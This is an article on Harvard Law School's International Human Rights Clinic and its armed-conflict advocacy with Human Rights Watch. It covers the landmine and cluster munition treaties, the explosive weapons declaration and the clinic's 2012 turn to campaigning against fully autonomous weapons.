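# Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic: its armed conflict work and its turn to autonomous weapons

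## The clinic, its partners and the landmine ban

The International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School is a teaching clinic where law students work on human rights cases and campaigns, supervised by experienced lawyers. Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer and field researcher, has led its work on armed conflict since 2005, mostly in partnership with Human Rights Watch, a New York organisation that investigates abuses around the world and also employs her. The two organisations have pressed for a ban on cluster munitions (weapons that open and scatter many small bombs), for limits on bombing and shelling in towns and, since November 2012, for a ban on weapons that would select and attack targets without human input. These campaigns followed the model of the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel landmines, in which the clinic played no part.

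### A clinic inside an academic program

In a law school clinic, students earn academic credit by working on real matters for clients or partner organisations, and a lawyer on the teaching staff is responsible for the quality of the work. A human rights clinic spends much of its time investigating abuses, writing reports and arguing before international bodies. It may also go to court. Harvard's clinic spent years suing a former president of Bolivia over killings in 2003.

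In 1983 a group of students asked Harvard Law School for an institute devoted to human rights. In March 1984 the dean, James Vorenberg, launched the Human Rights Program, with Henry Steiner, a professor of international law, as its first director. The program was purely academic at first. Some of the faculty suspected that it was a political enterprise in disguise, and Steiner took care to prove them wrong. In the program's anniversary magazine (2006), he denied that it had ever been "another human rights NGO that happened to be situated in a university".

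Clinical teaching developed during the 1990s. The *History* of Harvard Law School's Human Rights Program traces it to Jennie Green, then administrative director, whose projects were lawsuits. Peter Rosenblum, associate director from 1996 to 2002, had worked for three human rights organisations, and he took students beyond the courts to work with campaigning groups and international financial institutions. James Cavallaro followed in September 2002. In 2004 the law school formally established the clinic as part of the Program, under his direction. Sixty-two students did clinical work in 2004–05, and 98 did the following year. According to Cavallaro's curriculum vitae, the staff had grown from one supervisor to ten instructors by the time he left in 2011. The clinic separated from the Program in 2021, and Susan Farbstein now directs it.

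Cavallaro had also worked for Human Rights Watch, opening its Brazil office in 1994 and running it for five years. In June 2005 Human Rights Watch published a report on the persecution of the Ahmadiyya religious community in Bangladesh that had started as a draft from the Program and a Harvard student group. Harvard students were already writing for Human Rights Watch when Docherty arrived, though not about weapons.

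### Docherty's two posts

Docherty studied history in college and expected to get a doctorate in it, but chose journalism instead. In 1998, as a reporter for the *Middlesex News* in Massachusetts, she persuaded her editor to send her to Bosnia for ten days with American and NATO peacekeepers. There, according to a profile by Harvard Law School, she worked with a translator for the first time, interviewed victims of human rights abuses and saw what weapons leave behind after a war. She had already applied to the law school, and her acceptance letter came the week she left.

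She graduated in 2001 and started a fellowship at Human Rights Watch on 12 September, the day after the attacks on New York and Washington. Six months later she was in Afghanistan researching the use of cluster munitions, and in 2003 she reached Baghdad three weeks after the city fell. She interviewed for a job at the clinic in 2005 on a rented mobile phone, during a layover on her way to Darfur. In a 2019 interview with Harvard Law School, she recalled that when she was a student there was nothing like the hands-on work in armed conflict that students can do now.

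Docherty kept her job at Human Rights Watch when she joined Harvard. She was for years a senior researcher in Human Rights Watch's Arms Division, and Forum on the Arms Trade's *Bonnie Docherty* lists her later title as senior arms adviser. At Harvard, she is a lecturer on law and an associate director of the clinic, where she runs the armed conflict initiative she founded in 2018.

This double appointment is the simplest explanation for why most of the clinic's weapons reports carry both organizations' names. *Reports & Briefing Papers*, a list from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Program, includes a memorandum on incendiary weapons from November 2019 and papers on explosive weapons and fully autonomous weapons from June 2020, all issued with Human Rights Watch. The clinic has also worked with other partners, including the campaign to abolish nuclear weapons and, on the toxic remnants of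 war, a British group called the Conflict and Environment Observatory. The usual arrangement gives Human Rights Watch a steady supply of legal research and gives students a place in campaigns that a university could hardly enter alone. It also means that when the clinic and Human Rights Watch agree about a weapon, their agreement is usually not independent confirmation, because the same people did the work.

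### The law before the ban

International humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, restrained the use of landmines before any treaty banned them. Its rule of distinction requires parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian property. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Under the Martens Clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it at the 1899 Hague peace conference, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect people in cases that no treaty covers. Lawyers still disagree about whether the clause binds states by itself or only guides the interpretation of other rules.

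Antipersonnel mines are hard to reconcile with the first two rules. The victim sets off the mine, so nobody decides at the moment of the explosion whether that person is a soldier or a civilian. The officer who lays a minefield can do little to estimate civilian harm, because the mines may stay live for decades after the fighting stops. But general rules still leave each commander to judge whether a particular use is lawful. Campaigners wanted to remove that judgment by banning the mines outright.

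### How the ban came about

Asia Watch (a branch of Human Rights Watch) and Physicians for Human Rights sent a team to Cambodia that included an orthopaedic surgeon, and in 1991 they published *Landmines in Cambodia: The Coward's War*. According to the National Library of Medicine, the report led six organisations to found the International Campaign to Ban Landmines: Human Rights Watch, Physicians for Human Rights, Handicap International, Medico International, the Mines Advisory Group and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. Jody Williams, an American activist, became the coordinator. The coalition later grew to more than 1,400 groups in 90 countries.

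The obvious place to seek a ban was the Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, one of which already dealt with mines. Its members decide by consensus, so in practice a single government can block a proposal, and the text that passes tends to be what the most reluctant government will accept. In May 1996 the members revised the mines protocol to set technical conditions. Antipersonnel mines had to contain enough metal for a detector to find them, and mines outside fenced, marked and guarded fields had to destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time. States could put off the main technical requirements for up to nine years. Armies could still use antipersonnel mines, and the campaign regarded the outcome as a failure.

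That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of the following year to sign a complete ban. States that wanted a ban negotiated one among themselves, outside the CCW, with campaigners present. The rules at the final conference in Oslo allowed a two-thirds vote, so no single delegation could block the text. The delegates adopted it on 18 September 1997. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 122 countries signed it in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December. The campaign and Williams won that year's Nobel Peace Prize.

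The Mine Ban Treaty, which entered into force on 1 March 1999, prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines. It requires members to destroy their stockpiles within four years and clear the mines in their ground within ten, and it calls for help to survivors (Common Dreams, 2010). At the start of December 2025 it bound 166 countries, according to Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense* (2025).

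The model that later campaigns copied combines field evidence of harm to civilians, a broad coalition that takes the evidence to governments, and negotiation among willing states in a forum where nobody holds a veto. Negotiating only among willing states leaves others outside the treaty. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States all accepted the weak CCW protocol of 1996, but none of them has joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Supporters of the ban answer that a strong treaty stigmatises a weapon even among governments that don't join. But Russian forces have used at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine in Ukraine since 2022, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on that effect.

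Campaigners call this approach humanitarian disarmament. It means banning or limiting weapons because of the harm they do to people and the environment, whereas older arms control put national security and the balance between states first. Its treaties therefore tend to pair prohibitions with duties to clear land and assist victims. INEW's *Statement on Proposed Mine Ban Treaty Withdrawal from Humanitarian Disarmament Campaigns*, which several international coalitions issued together, credits the Mine Ban Treaty with laying the foundation for this approach, and MAG (formerly the Mines Advisory Group) describes the 2008 cluster munition convention as inspired by the treaty.

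### What connects the clinic to landmines

The clinic could not have helped make the landmine treaty, because delegates adopted it seven years before the clinic's formal founding and a year before Docherty, still a newspaper reporter, went to Bosnia. The clinic's *Armed Conflict & Civilian Protection* lists landmines among the weapons whose bans the clinic and its students have been "heavily involved" in seeking. For landmines, that can only refer to work on a treaty that already existed.

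The clinic is connected to the landmine ban through people who learned the method in the 1990s and kept using it. Steve Goose campaigned against landmines for Human Rights Watch and headed its Arms Division while Docherty worked there. Williams later took up autonomous weapons. Ken Rutherford, who lost his legs to a mine in Somalia, co-founded the Landmine Survivors Network and then worked for the cluster munition treaty. He came to Harvard to speak at a two-day symposium on civilian harm that Docherty organised, and he came to admire her students' work on neglected areas of the law. Harvard Law School's *HRP Hosts Symposium on Civilian Harm Caused by Armed Conflict* describes the event.

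There is little sign of landmine work by the clinic itself. Its index of web pages lists hundreds of titles from 2017 to May 2026, but the only ones on landmines are a publication, a news item about it, and a 2018 event with Nobel laureates. Students may have done more in the clinic's first decade.

The one publication came at a bad moment for the treaty. Between 27 June and 20 August 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave formal notice that they were leaving, citing the threat from Russia. Human Rights Watch objected in *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) that the withdrawals put civilians at risk unnecessarily. Ukraine instead declared on 21 July that it had "suspended" the treaty, probably because withdrawing would not have released it during the war. A withdrawal normally takes effect after six months, but if the departing state is at war when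 that period ends, it remains bound until the war is over.

In September Human Rights Watch and the clinic responded with a short legal paper, *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty "Suspension"* (2025). Ukraine had relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a state suspend or leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. Its government argued that Ukraine had joined the landmine ban trusting the security assurances that Russia, Britain and the United States gave it in 1994, and could not have foreseen a Russian invasion. The paper argues that any state joining a treaty about weapons of war can foresee a war of some kind. The landmine treaty's prohibitions apply "under any circumstances", a phrase its drafters took from the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the treaty allows no reservations. The paper also argues that Article 73 of the Vienna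 Convention excludes the outbreak of hostilities from Article 62.

The argument from Article 73 is weaker than the argument from the treaty's own words. Article 73 does not settle how war affects a treaty. It removes the legal basis Ukraine chose for its suspension, but it does not forbid suspension. The treaty's phrase "under any circumstances" comes much closer to forbidding it, especially when read with the withdrawal clause, under which a state at war remains bound by its obligations.

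The paper urged governments to object by 17 October and to declare at their December meeting that the treaty does not allow suspension. Handicap International's *Joint statement on Ukraine's suspension of Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) soon cited it as authority for the central legal claim. The signatories of Human Rights Watch's *Joint Civil Society Statement on Ukraine's Unlawful Suspension of the Mine Ban* (2025) include the coalitions against landmines and cluster munitions, nuclear weapons, explosive weapons in towns, and killer robots.

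The paper briefly discusses the five withdrawals, calling them deeply disturbing but legally distinct from Ukraine's step, since none of the five countries was at war and the treaty allows members to leave. Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reported that some delegations at the December meeting in Geneva acknowledged the departing states' security concerns, while others denied that mines have any military value that could justify the harm. The Baltic states left that month, and Poland was the last of the five to leave, on 20 February 2026. In November, Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) gave the toll for 2025 as at least 6,929 people killed or injured, the highest annual figure since 2020.

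## Cluster munitions and explosive weapons, from field research to treaty text

The clinic came too late to work on the landmine treaty, but it did work on the next one, on cluster munitions. These weapons endanger civilians both during an attack and afterward. In an attack, dozens or hundreds of small bombs, called submunitions, can cover an area as large as a football field. Those that fail to explode remain in fields and gardens, where they can go off if somebody disturbs them. Human Rights Watch had studied both dangers for years and had called for a moratorium in 1999. Clinic students first joined that work in south Lebanon.

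### South Lebanon after the 2006 war

Israel and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, fought for 34 days in July and August 2006. During the war, Human Rights Watch researchers confirmed an Israeli cluster munition attack on the village of Blida on 19 July. After the ceasefire they surveyed southern Lebanon for six days, then returned for several days in mid-September and a week in late October. They investigated more than 50 strikes, collected physical evidence, visited hospitals and interviewed dozens of civilians. In Israel they spoke to four soldiers from rocket and artillery units that had fired the weapons, and later to the army's lawyers.

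Human Rights Watch's *Flooding South Lebanon* (2008) set out the findings three months before the final treaty talks. Docherty wrote it with her Human Rights Watch colleagues Marc Garlasco and Steve Goose. Two clinic students, Thomas Becker and Stacy Humes-Schulz, contributed to the text and were part of the seven-person field team, but Human Rights Watch, not the clinic, ran the investigation.

Most of the main figures came from the United Nations mine action centre in south Lebanon. It estimated that Israel had fired as many as four million submunitions in 962 strikes. UN officials said 90 percent of the strikes came in the last 72 hours of the war, when a settlement was already in sight. Clearance experts compared the submunitions they were finding with the number of strikes and estimated that many types failed about 25 percent of the time. That left hundreds of thousands of live duds,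 possibly a million. By 15 January 2008 the duds had killed or injured at least 192 civilians and 29 deminers. A Lebanese centre with its own records counted 239 civilians and 33 deminers.

The researchers' own contribution was to investigate what the gunners had been aiming at in each village. In more than 40 towns and villages, they found clear evidence of Hezbollah forces in only one. They concluded that the attacks were indiscriminate and disproportionate, and in some places possibly war crimes. Human Rights Watch acknowledged that the evidence on targets was weakened because most people had fled by the last three days of the war, and those who stayed were sheltering indoors and could see little. The finding on duds is firmer. Israel had used cluster munitions in Lebanon in 1978 and 1982, and duds from those years were still a danger when the 2006 war began, so its commanders could foresee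 that new duds would endanger families returning home.

Israel answered that it had fired only at legitimate military objectives, mostly in open country, and had warned residents to leave. An internal army inquiry found that units had fired into populated areas against regulations, but it cleared the army of breaking the law. Israel also pointed out, correctly, that no treaty prohibited cluster munitions, which gave campaigners a strong argument for writing one.

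### From the CCW to Dublin

Campaigners had been asking CCW members for new rules since 2001. At the treaty's review conference in November 2006, Sweden and 24 other states proposed a declaration calling for a ban, but other members blocked it, as former clinic student Jessica Corsi recounts in *Towards Peace Through Legal Innovation* (2009). The conference agreed only to another round of expert talks. On 17 November, Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced that his government would hold its own conference.

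Forty-six countries met in Oslo the following February and committed to concluding a treaty by the end of 2008 to prohibit cluster munitions that "cause unacceptable harm to ...". The procedure followed that of the landmine negotiations. John Borrie, a United Nations disarmament researcher who followed the talks closely, describes in *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* (2008) how attendance grew from 68 states in Lima to 138 registered in Vienna, many of them poor countries with submunitions in their soil.

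States disagreed about which cluster munitions caused "unacceptable harm", and Britain, France and others wanted to keep models they considered accurate and reliable. Several armies owned the M85, a submunition that in some versions carries a self-destruct device meant to prevent duds. In Vienna in December 2007, Norwegian military researchers, the charity Norwegian People's Aid and a British bomb disposal expert presented test results alongside surveys from south Lebanon, where Israel had fired M85s in large numbers. Their evidence showed that the device did not make the weapon safe enough, and the case for exempting it never regained support. This is the clearest instance of field evidence shaping a clause of the treaty, but the evidence did not come from the clinic. The final definition exempts only weapons that meet all of several criteria, including that they contain fewer than ten submunitions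 and that each submunition meets a minimum weight, can find a single target, and has electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation systems.

The final negotiations opened in Dublin on 19 May 2008 without the United States. In Britain, a key US ally, retired generals wrote to *The Times* in favour of a ban and campaigners lobbied Parliament and the press. In the second week of talks, Prime Minister Gordon Brown overruled his negotiators, who had been defending Britain's remaining stocks. On 30 May, 107 governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of the weapons and requires members to clear land and help victims. Ninety-four states signed it that December.

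The Cluster Munition Coalition, an alliance of some 300 organisations that Human Rights Watch co-chaired, did the lobbying and supplied the experts who spoke in the chamber. Four clinic students (Corsi, Christopher Rogers, Emily Broad and Alison Kamhi) gave the coalition legal help. Mike Jones, writing for Harvard Law School, reports that they drafted alternative treaty language, wrote memoranda for member groups and gave a briefing on signature and ratification.

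### Fighting alongside a state outside the treaty

One of the last disputes in Dublin was over joint military operations, or interoperability. Article 1(c) of the draft said that members must never "assist, encourage or induce anyone" to do what the treaty prohibits. US allies feared that their soldiers could face prosecution for ordinary cooperation. Britain, for example, has joined the treaty, but the United States has not. British officers might help plan an American air raid that used cluster munitions, or a British tanker might refuel the aircraft.

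On the opening day, Human Rights Watch and the clinic gave delegates a memorandum on the problem. Two students researched and wrote it, and Docherty supervised them and edited it. In *Interoperability and the Prohibition on Assistance*, Corsi and Rogers (2008) asked governments to leave the clause unchanged and said any clarification could go in the negotiating record, in declarations on ratification, or in national law.

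The students mainly argued that the words already had a settled and manageable meaning. The Mine Ban Treaty contains almost the same clause, and its members had generally understood the clause to ban help only when it was linked to a specific prohibited act. A member could join an operation with a country that used mines, and its medics could treat a soldier injured while laying them. But the member could not plan for the use of mines, train others to use them, or guard or transport them. Britain itself had listed most of these activities as unacceptable. Armies had also learned to work together despite legal differences. During the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO let members refuse bombing missions they thought unlawful, and in Iraq in 2003 coalition members could use a "red card" to reject a proposed target.

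Corsi and Rogers then criticized four rival proposals. Britain wanted to delete the clause, but they replied that later interpreters would read a deliberate deletion as permission to assist. Japan wanted to limit the ban on assistance to developing, producing and acquiring the weapons, which would have let members help others use them. France proposed an article stating that nothing in the convention should prevent interoperability, and the students pointed out that this could override even the ban on use. Germany wanted to protect "mere participation" in joint operations. The students argued that the existing clause already allowed that, and that Germany's wording was loose enough to cover providing target intelligence for a cluster strike.

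The memorandum is strongest on precedent. Its claim that cluster munitions were losing their military value, and that allies would therefore seldom use them, is less convincing. Some American officers did say so after Iraq, but Russia's war in Ukraine has since shown that armies still want the weapon. The students also promise that the clause would make things harder for allies who used cluster munitions but would barely disturb joint operations. These two claims are in some tension, because both can be true only if the ally adapts.

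A Swiss ambassador, Christine Schraner Burgener, ran the talks on this issue with fewer than 20 delegations, which settled on a separate provision, Article 21. In the official UN text, its first two paragraphs provide that members must encourage other states to join the convention and must make their best efforts to discourage them from using cluster munitions. Paragraph 3 allows members, "notwithstanding the provisions of Article 1" and in accordance with international law, to engage in military cooperation and operations with states that might do what the convention prohibits. Under paragraph 4, a member still may not itself develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use cluster munitions, or expressly request their use where it has exclusive control over the choice of munitions.

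Campaigners objected that the list does not mention assistance, so a government could claim that refuelling the aircraft or passing on the coordinates is lawful. The word "itself" also leaves room to argue that a member may let an ally keep stockpiles on its soil. Britain had sought an explicit right to host allied forces with such stockpiles, because American bases on British territory probably held cluster munitions, but it dropped the request in the face of wide opposition. On the last Wednesday, the coalition's representatives asked the conference president, Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, to spell out the ban on assistance more fully. According to Borrie, Canada refused any further change and O'Ceallaigh left the text as it was.

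The treaty kept the clause the students had defended, but it also included the kind of separate article they had warned against, though a narrower one than France's version. Jones credits their arguments with helping to produce the duty to encourage allies to abide by the treaty, the first language of its kind in a weapons treaty. This is the law school's own account, and the students' influence can't be measured because so many people contributed to the text.

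Once the treaty was drafted, the argument turned to the interpretation of Article 21, which some military partners of the United States read as permitting certain kinds of assistance. In *Staying True to the Ban on Cluster Munitions*, written for Human Rights Watch, Docherty, Agule and colleagues (2009) rejected that reading. The clinic joined the argument with a set of questions and answers, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2010), which holds that members may take part in joint operations only if they do not assist with a prohibited act.

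This is the better reading of the article as a whole. A treaty that obliges its members to discourage the use of a weapon makes little sense if it also lets them help deliver that weapon. But "notwithstanding" is a strong word, and the other side can use an argument from the 2008 memorandum itself. In arguing against deletion, Corsi and Rogers had cited the view that a treaty's text takes precedence over its general purpose.

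### The weaker protocol of 2011

The CCW's members kept discussing cluster munitions after Dublin. At their review conference in Geneva in November 2011, they considered a draft protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed the use of many newer ones. The United States led the effort to adopt it, with support from Russia, China, Israel, India and South Korea.

The case for it had some merit. These governments had large arsenals and no plans to join the convention, so binding them to a partial rule might spare more civilians than leaving them outside a complete ban. Stephen Mull, an American official, had made a similar point during the Dublin talks, saying that no agreement would meet its humanitarian goal without the major producers and users.

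According to Harvard Law School, the clinic and Human Rights Watch replied in a joint paper that states had never before adopted a treaty on the laws of war that protected civilians less than an existing treaty on the same subject. They argued that the protocol would make newer cluster munitions acceptable again and give governments an easier alternative to the ban. Like the case for the landmine ban, this argument depends on the belief that stigma works. If that belief is wrong, the campaigners were rejecting a modest restriction on the biggest arsenals for the sake of a principle. Nobody could prove in 2011 whether it was right, and the evidence since then is mixed.

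Three students, Anna Crowe, Nicolette Boehland and Robert Yoskowitz, went to Geneva with Docherty as members of the Human Rights Watch delegation. Boehland had been in Lebanon with Docherty that September for a meeting of the convention's members, where they watched soldiers blow up a dud from 2006. In Geneva the draft changed daily, and the students worked up to 18 hours a day, explaining the legal effect of each change to delegates and correcting rumours about procedure. According to their account, published by the clinic, the United States circulated amended language on the Thursday but waited to propose it formally until an hour and a half before the conference was due to end.

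After a short recess the chair asked whether anyone opposed adoption. The delegate of Costa Rica, speaking for 50 states, answered, "We are opposed." At 7:05 p.m. on 25 November the chair found no consensus and dropped the matter. The consensus rule, which had kept a ban out of the CCW in 2006, had now blocked the alternative to a ban. The students supplied legal analysis, but the 50 governments made the decision, after years of work by the wider coalition. By then at least 20 students had worked on cluster munitions at the clinic.

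### The convention in 2026

Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) put the membership of the Convention on Cluster Munitions at 124 countries in September, probably including about a dozen that have signed but not ratified. Lithuania became the first country to leave, citing the threat from Russia, with effect from 6 March 2025.

In December 2008, Docherty predicted that international opinion would discourage the United States from using cluster munitions, White reported in *HLS Activists Laud Weapons Treaty* for Harvard's student newspaper. In July 2023, the United States decided to send them to Ukraine, and Docherty published a critique within days. The clinic has continued its work on cluster munitions with papers on national legislation (2020) and on why governments should condemn all use of the weapon (2021). In *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), Victoria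 Yusupov of the clinic's armed conflict initiative noted new threats of procurement and proliferation.

Civilian casualties from cluster munitions were rising again when the treaty's members held their third review conference in Vientiane, Laos, in September 2026. Laos is one of the countries the weapon has harmed most. The members adopted a new five-year action plan, which gives more attention to environmental damage than any before it, according to CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026).

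### Explosive weapons in populated areas

The clinic finished its main work on the text of the cluster munition convention before it took up autonomous weapons in November 2012. Much of its work on explosive weapons in populated areas came later, alongside the autonomous weapons campaign. The Forum on the Arms Trade's list of Docherty's publications includes a paper on negotiating a treaty on killer robots, dated 10 November 2022, and an article on the new explosive weapons declaration, dated 23 November.

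When an army uses ordinary artillery shells, mortar rounds, rockets or aircraft bombs in a town, the effects can spread well beyond the target, because some of these weapons have a large blast, some are inaccurate, and some arrive in salvos. They also have indirect effects, which people in the field call reverberating effects. For example, a shell that cuts a power line may stop a hospital's equipment several streets away. Docherty and clinic students studied these effects in eastern Ukraine with PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, and published their findings on health care in 2017 as *Operating under Fire*. Shelling had damaged hospitals and cut their water and electricity, and the danger kept both staff and patients away.

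Austria opened the diplomatic process with a conference in Vienna in October 2019, and Ireland then led the drafting. The aim from the start was a political declaration, which governments endorse without taking on legal obligations. A ban like the one on landmines was never realistic, because explosive weapons make up most of what armies fire, while landmines and cluster munitions are narrow categories that an army can give up. The harm from explosive weapons depends heavily on where they land, so the remedy has to be a rule about use, and governments were unwilling to accept a binding rule that might restrict them in the next urban battle. A declaration could also attract states that stay away from humanitarian treaties. The United States endorsed the declaration, although it has joined neither the landmine nor the cluster munition ban.

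More than 80 countries endorsed a political declaration on explosive weapons in Dublin on 18 November 2022. They promised mainly to adopt policies and practices that help avoid civilian harm, including by "restricting or refraining as appropriate from" the use of explosive weapons in populated areas when this may be expected to harm civilians. Campaigners had wanted a plain commitment to avoid using weapons with wide area effects in towns, but the words "as appropriate" leave commanders considerable discretion.

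Docherty took part in the negotiations, while the International Network on Explosive Weapons, a coalition that includes Human Rights Watch, led the campaign. The clinic's distinctive contribution was again to interpret a compromise. *Safeguarding Civilians*, which it published with Human Rights Watch shortly before the ceremony, argues that states should refrain from using explosive weapons with wide area effects in populated areas, because civilian harm is then foreseeable, and should restrict the use of all other explosive weapons there. This is a sensible reading that gives "refrain" and "restrict" separate meanings. But it is harder to press on governments than the clinic's reading of Article 21, because Article 21 is part of a treaty and this commitment is not legally binding.

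In April 2024 the clinic and Human Rights Watch published *Destroying Cultural Heritage*, which extended the argument from people and hospitals to museums, archives, places of worship and historic buildings. It urged governments to protect these places as part of carrying out the declaration. A few days later, the endorsing states met in Oslo to discuss how to carry it out.

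## Taking up fully autonomous weapons in 2012

In 2012 the clinic began working on weapons that would choose and attack targets on their own. Docherty called them fully autonomous weapons, and campaigners also call them killer robots. Unlike cluster munitions, which had killed civilians for decades before the clinic worked on them, these weapons were not yet known to have hurt anyone.

### How the subject reached the clinic

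A few specialists were already worried. Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, had become a vocal critic of the technology. In 2010 Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned that the concerns it raised had gone "almost entirely unexamined by human rights or humanitarian actors". Duck of Minerva, an academic blog on world politics, recorded the other early steps. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and philosophers, proposed a norm against autonomous weapons at a meeting in Berlin in 2010. The president of the International Committee of the Red Cross made a statement on them in September 2011. In April 2012 Article 36 became the first campaigning organisation to suggest an outright ban.

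Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, has studied why the big organisations took so long to take up autonomous weapons and then joined so readily once Human Rights Watch took the lead. In *The Politics of Advocacy*, published in World Politics Review, she points out that the issue was an odd choice, because the weapons did not exist and the public had barely heard of them, while depleted uranium and remotely piloted drones were already causing alarm. In her book *"Lost" Causes*, she looks for an explanation in vetting, the process by which prominent organisations decide which causes to adopt. Article 36's call for a ban drew little attention, but Human Rights Watch's call seven months later drew a great deal, which fits that account.

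Jody Williams, the landmine campaigner, encouraged Human Rights Watch and the clinic to take up the issue of fully autonomous weapons. The two organisations published a report, *Losing Humanity*, on 19 November 2012 and thanked her in it for her encouragement. Human Rights Watch announced the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London on 23 April 2013 and became its coordinator. A year later the campaign had 51 member organisations in 24 countries.

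### Writing about a weapon with no victims

Docherty researched and wrote the 50-page report. Two students at the clinic, Julia Fitzpatrick and Trevor Keck, contributed to the research and writing, and Steve Goose edited it. In south Lebanon, Docherty and her colleagues had walked through villages and interviewed the injured. For this report there were no strike sites to visit, so the researchers used military planning papers, manufacturers' brochures, legal commentaries and the writings of roboticists and philosophers.

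Sharkey gave a telephone interview in September 2012 and reviewed the draft for technical accuracy. He knew the field but already opposed the weapons, and a reviewer who disagreed would have improved the report's confident claims about what machines would never do. Docherty did present the opposing case at some length, using that side's own sources.

The planning papers gave her good reason for concern. A US Army roadmap for ground robots called full autonomy the "ultimate goal". Several weapons were already close to full autonomy. The US Navy had used the Phalanx, a gun that detects and fires at incoming missiles, since 1980. South Korea was testing a sentry robot on its border with the North that could detect people two miles away by day. It needed a human command to fire, though an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode.

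### The argument of the report

Docherty sorted robotic weapons by how much people take part in an attack. A weapon with a human "in the loop" attacks only on a person's command, as armed drones did at the time. One with a human "on the loop" can choose and attack targets itself, while an operator watches and can override it. One with the human "out of the loop" acts without any human input.

The proposed ban covered the last group and weapons supervised in name only. An operator may have half a second to overrule the computer, and people tend to trust an automated system despite evidence that it is wrong. One person supervising a swarm of dozens of aircraft may be unable to follow what each is doing. The report left the question of exactly how much supervision is enough to further study. It excluded defensive guns like the Phalanx from the ban, treating them as automatic because they carry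 out a pre-programmed sequence in a structured setting.

The legal argument starts with distinction, the requirement to tell fighters from civilians. In many recent wars fighters have worn no uniform, so soldiers have to judge by behaviour. Docherty imagines a frightened mother running after her two children and shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A person would recognise her fear and the game, but a machine might register two armed individuals and a third person running towards it. Docherty argues that better sensors would not solve this, because understanding someone's intentions requires the ability to identify with them.

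Proportionality would be hard to judge even if an autonomous aircraft correctly located an enemy leader in a city. Cars keep moving around the target, and a school bus may appear, so the expected harm changes from moment to moment. The military value of killing the leader also varies, depending on who the leader is and on the stage of the war. Docherty argues that no algorithm can weigh the harm against that value, because the law leaves the comparison to the judgment of a reasonable commander.

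Docherty also invoked the Martens Clause. As evidence of the public conscience, she cited a survey in which more than half the participants found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take life. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who helped run the survey, supports developing the weapons, which makes the result harder to dismiss. But the sample was too small to show what the public thought, and Docherty acknowledged that there was no consensus.

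The remaining arguments concern restraints outside the law. A soldier can lawfully shoot a child who points a gun at him, but he may remember his own children and hold fire. Troops sometimes refuse a dictator's order to fire on their fellow citizens, whereas robots would obey. Leaders who risk none of their own soldiers may go to war more readily, leaving civilians in the war zone to suffer the harm.

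Finally, Docherty asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon killed someone unlawfully. A commander is liable for a subordinate's crime if he knew or should have known of it and failed to prevent or punish it, but he may be unable to foresee what an autonomous weapon will do, and he cannot punish it. A programmer is criminally liable only for intended harm. Manufacturers are rarely liable for how armies use their products, and few war victims can afford to sue in a foreign court. The robot could not feel punishment, and punishing it would mean little to the victims. She concluded that states should prohibit the development, production and use of these weapons by treaty before investing too much in them to give them up.

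### The Pentagon's directive

Two days after the report came out, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, the first public policy by any country on autonomy in weapons. The directive was almost certainly not a reply to the report, since a large department takes longer than two days to draft and clear a policy.

The directive allowed autonomous weapons to use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming, and only against equipment. Weapons under human supervision could select targets to defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, but could not select people as targets. Anything beyond these limits needed approval from two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before development and again before deployment.

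The clinic examined the directive in Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013). The review welcomed the directive as a de facto moratorium, then listed its gaps. The directive would lapse after ten years at most unless the department renewed it. The deputy secretary could waive many of the testing and training requirements in cases of "urgent military operational need", a term the directive did not define. It did not bind the CIA, which was then conducting its own drone strikes. It required "appropriate levels of human judgment" without explaining what was appropriate, and the reviewers asked whether one operator watching a dozen weapons would qualify.

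Others who wanted a ban read the directive differently. Mark Gubrud, writing for the robot arms control committee in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), thought the directive looked at first glance like a "stony rejection" of their demand, and Sharkey saw clearance to develop the weapons. Their reading is closer to the text, because a policy that sets out how officials can get a lethal autonomous weapon approved treats that weapon as a legitimate option. The clinic also described the directive as requiring a human "in the loop" for lethal force, which is stricter than the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment". But the generous reading was useful to the campaign. Human Rights Watch (2013) quoted Goose as saying that the policy showed the United States "shares our concern".

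### The critics and the clinic's replies

In the report, Docherty discussed a technical solution that Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, had already proposed. His "ethical governor" would make a weapon pass two tests before firing. The software would first check whether the attack broke any legal rule and whether orders required it. It would then estimate the military gain and the civilian damage, and permit the attack only if it minimized the damage relative to the target's military importance. Arkin expected such a machine to obey the law better than soldiers do, because it would not feel fear or anger or need to protect itself. He admitted that it was too early to know whether the design would work.

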